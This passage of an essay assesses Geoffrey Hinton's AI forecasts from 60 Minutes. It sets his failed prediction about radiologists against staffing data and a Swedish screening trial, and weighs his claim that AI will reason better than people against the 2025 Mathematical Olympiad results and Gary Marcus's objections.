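Hinton's main example of AI's benefits was health care. He said AI was "already comparable with radiologists at understanding what's going on in medical images". Marcus wrote, "Scott, this is your chance!" He wanted Pelley to ask about a prediction Hinton made in Toronto in 2016. Hinton said then that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

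Both deadlines have passed and radiologists are doing well. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, when Hinton spoke, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One hospital may not be typical, but the American College of Radiology also expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over the next 30 years.

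The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice would have been bad even if the prediction had come true on time, because radiologists do more than read images, and faster readings can lead doctors to order more scans. Radiologists also take years to train, so a country that followed the advice in 2016 would now be short of them.

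Hinton's claim about images on *60 Minutes* was narrower, and the employment figures don't test it. The word "comparable" was reasonable for some kinds of scan. In August 2023, Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* on a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings. But radiologists were still reading the scans, which fits Marcus's statement that the best results came from combining machine vision with human understanding.

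Hinton has accepted much of this criticism. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he told *The New York Times* he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed. He still thought the direction was right, and said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". In Pelley's April report, Sundar Pichai had similarly predicted that radiologists would have an AI "collaborator" within five to ten years, which might pick out the most serious cases and point out anything they had missed. Pelley could have used either forecast to question Hinton in October, and Marcus was right to call this a missed chance.

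### Whether AI can reason better than people

Marcus brought up the 2016 prediction just after Hinton had made another one. When Pelley asked about five years' time, Hinton said AI "may well be able to reason better than us". The forecast runs until October 2028, though "may well" stops short of a firm prediction. Hinton had rated AI's reasoning low at EmTech, where he said it was the area in which people were still better and put GPT-4 at "an IQ of like 80 or 90".

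In mathematics, the forecast already seemed likely to prove right by July 2025, less than two years after the broadcast. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. The systems had to write full proofs within the contest's time limit.

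These results badly weaken one of Marcus's objections, that AI systems weren't intelligent in the sense of reasoning flexibly and reliably about things they hadn't met before. He was describing the systems of 2023, and gave examples such as a chatbot that said two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks. But the Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the systems that solved them had to reason about something new rather than look up the answers, whether or not they understood their proofs as a mathematician would.

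Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof line by line. Most work can't be checked this way; an analyst's report, for example, can get every fact right and still miss the most important finding. Models also tend to favour their own output when rating quality, so people can't rely on them to detect such failings in their own work.

Marcus's objection about reliability holds despite the Olympiad results, because a system can do very well in a mathematics contest and still make mistakes in ordinary work. Hinton's forecast already looks better than his prediction about radiologists did at the same stage, and he told CBS in April 2025 that AI had developed "even faster than" he thought. But if "reason better than us" means doing a skilled researcher's whole job, success in a mathematics contest doesn't show that the forecast has come true.
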